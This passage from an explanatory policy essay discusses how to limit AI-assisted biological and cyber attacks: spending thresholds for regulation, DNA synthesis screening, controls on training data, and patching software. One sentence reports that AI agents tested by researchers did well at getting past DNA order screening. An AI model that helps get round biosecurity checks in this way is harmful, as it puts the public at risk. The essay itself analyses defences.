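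A spending threshold would miss small developers. A start-up that spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model for virology would fall far below any sensible threshold, even if its model were more dangerous than a large company's chatbot. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should replace every other rule, and they exclude specialised systems from their proposal. Their rules would also need some test of capability, because regulators cannot tell from a company's size which of its models to restrict.

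Ball is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. That is a weak reason to distrust the proposal, because he and Ramakrishnan wrote the paper before he joined OpenAI, and the proposal would put more duties on companies like it. His job is a better reason to look closely at how any such law sets the details, since large companies can afford lawyers to influence them.

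### Controlling the bottlenecks

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and makes an attack harder to carry out. In biology, the usual proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Screening protects people whether the attacker used a restricted model, an open-weight model or a textbook, and it doesn't affect ordinary uses of AI such as medical note-taking and legal drafting.

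Screening can offset help from a model at another stage. In the earlier invented example, a model that doubled the chance of successful production also doubled an attacker's overall chance, to 0.72%. If better screening halved the chance of acquiring materials, from 0.2 to 0.1, the total would return to its original level:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36%

The main weakness of screening is that attackers can look for the least careful supplier. If 95% of suppliers screen their orders well, a determined attacker will try to buy from the other 5%, so screening needs almost complete coverage, including abroad. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also did well at getting past screening, so it needs regular testing against new models, as a model's own safeguards do.

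Training data is a possible point of control earlier in the process. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that over 100 scientists want stricter limits on the use of sensitive biological data for training. A model trained without such data may be less able to help design a dangerous pathogen, and a jailbreak cannot remove this protection. But controls cannot retrieve data that is already public, and vaccine researchers may need the same data.

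For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent is fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that various attackers are now using AI agents to break into systems quickly and at scale, but that the flaws they exploit are simple and well understood (Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*). Restricting the most capable models would not stop these attacks. Organisations could prevent many of these attacks by keeping track of their systems, connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates promptly.

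Installing repairs too hastily can also cause damage. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack during a week of outages in November at US airlines, banks and an internal NSA network. According to a report relayed by ASPI, Wall Street executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems. The NSA outage followed repairs to PHP, a programming language that many websites use. While the outage lasts, a hospital that loses its records to a bad repair is not much better off than one that loses them to an attacker. A short delay before a powerful model's release can give maintainers and hospitals some of the time they need to write and test repairs.
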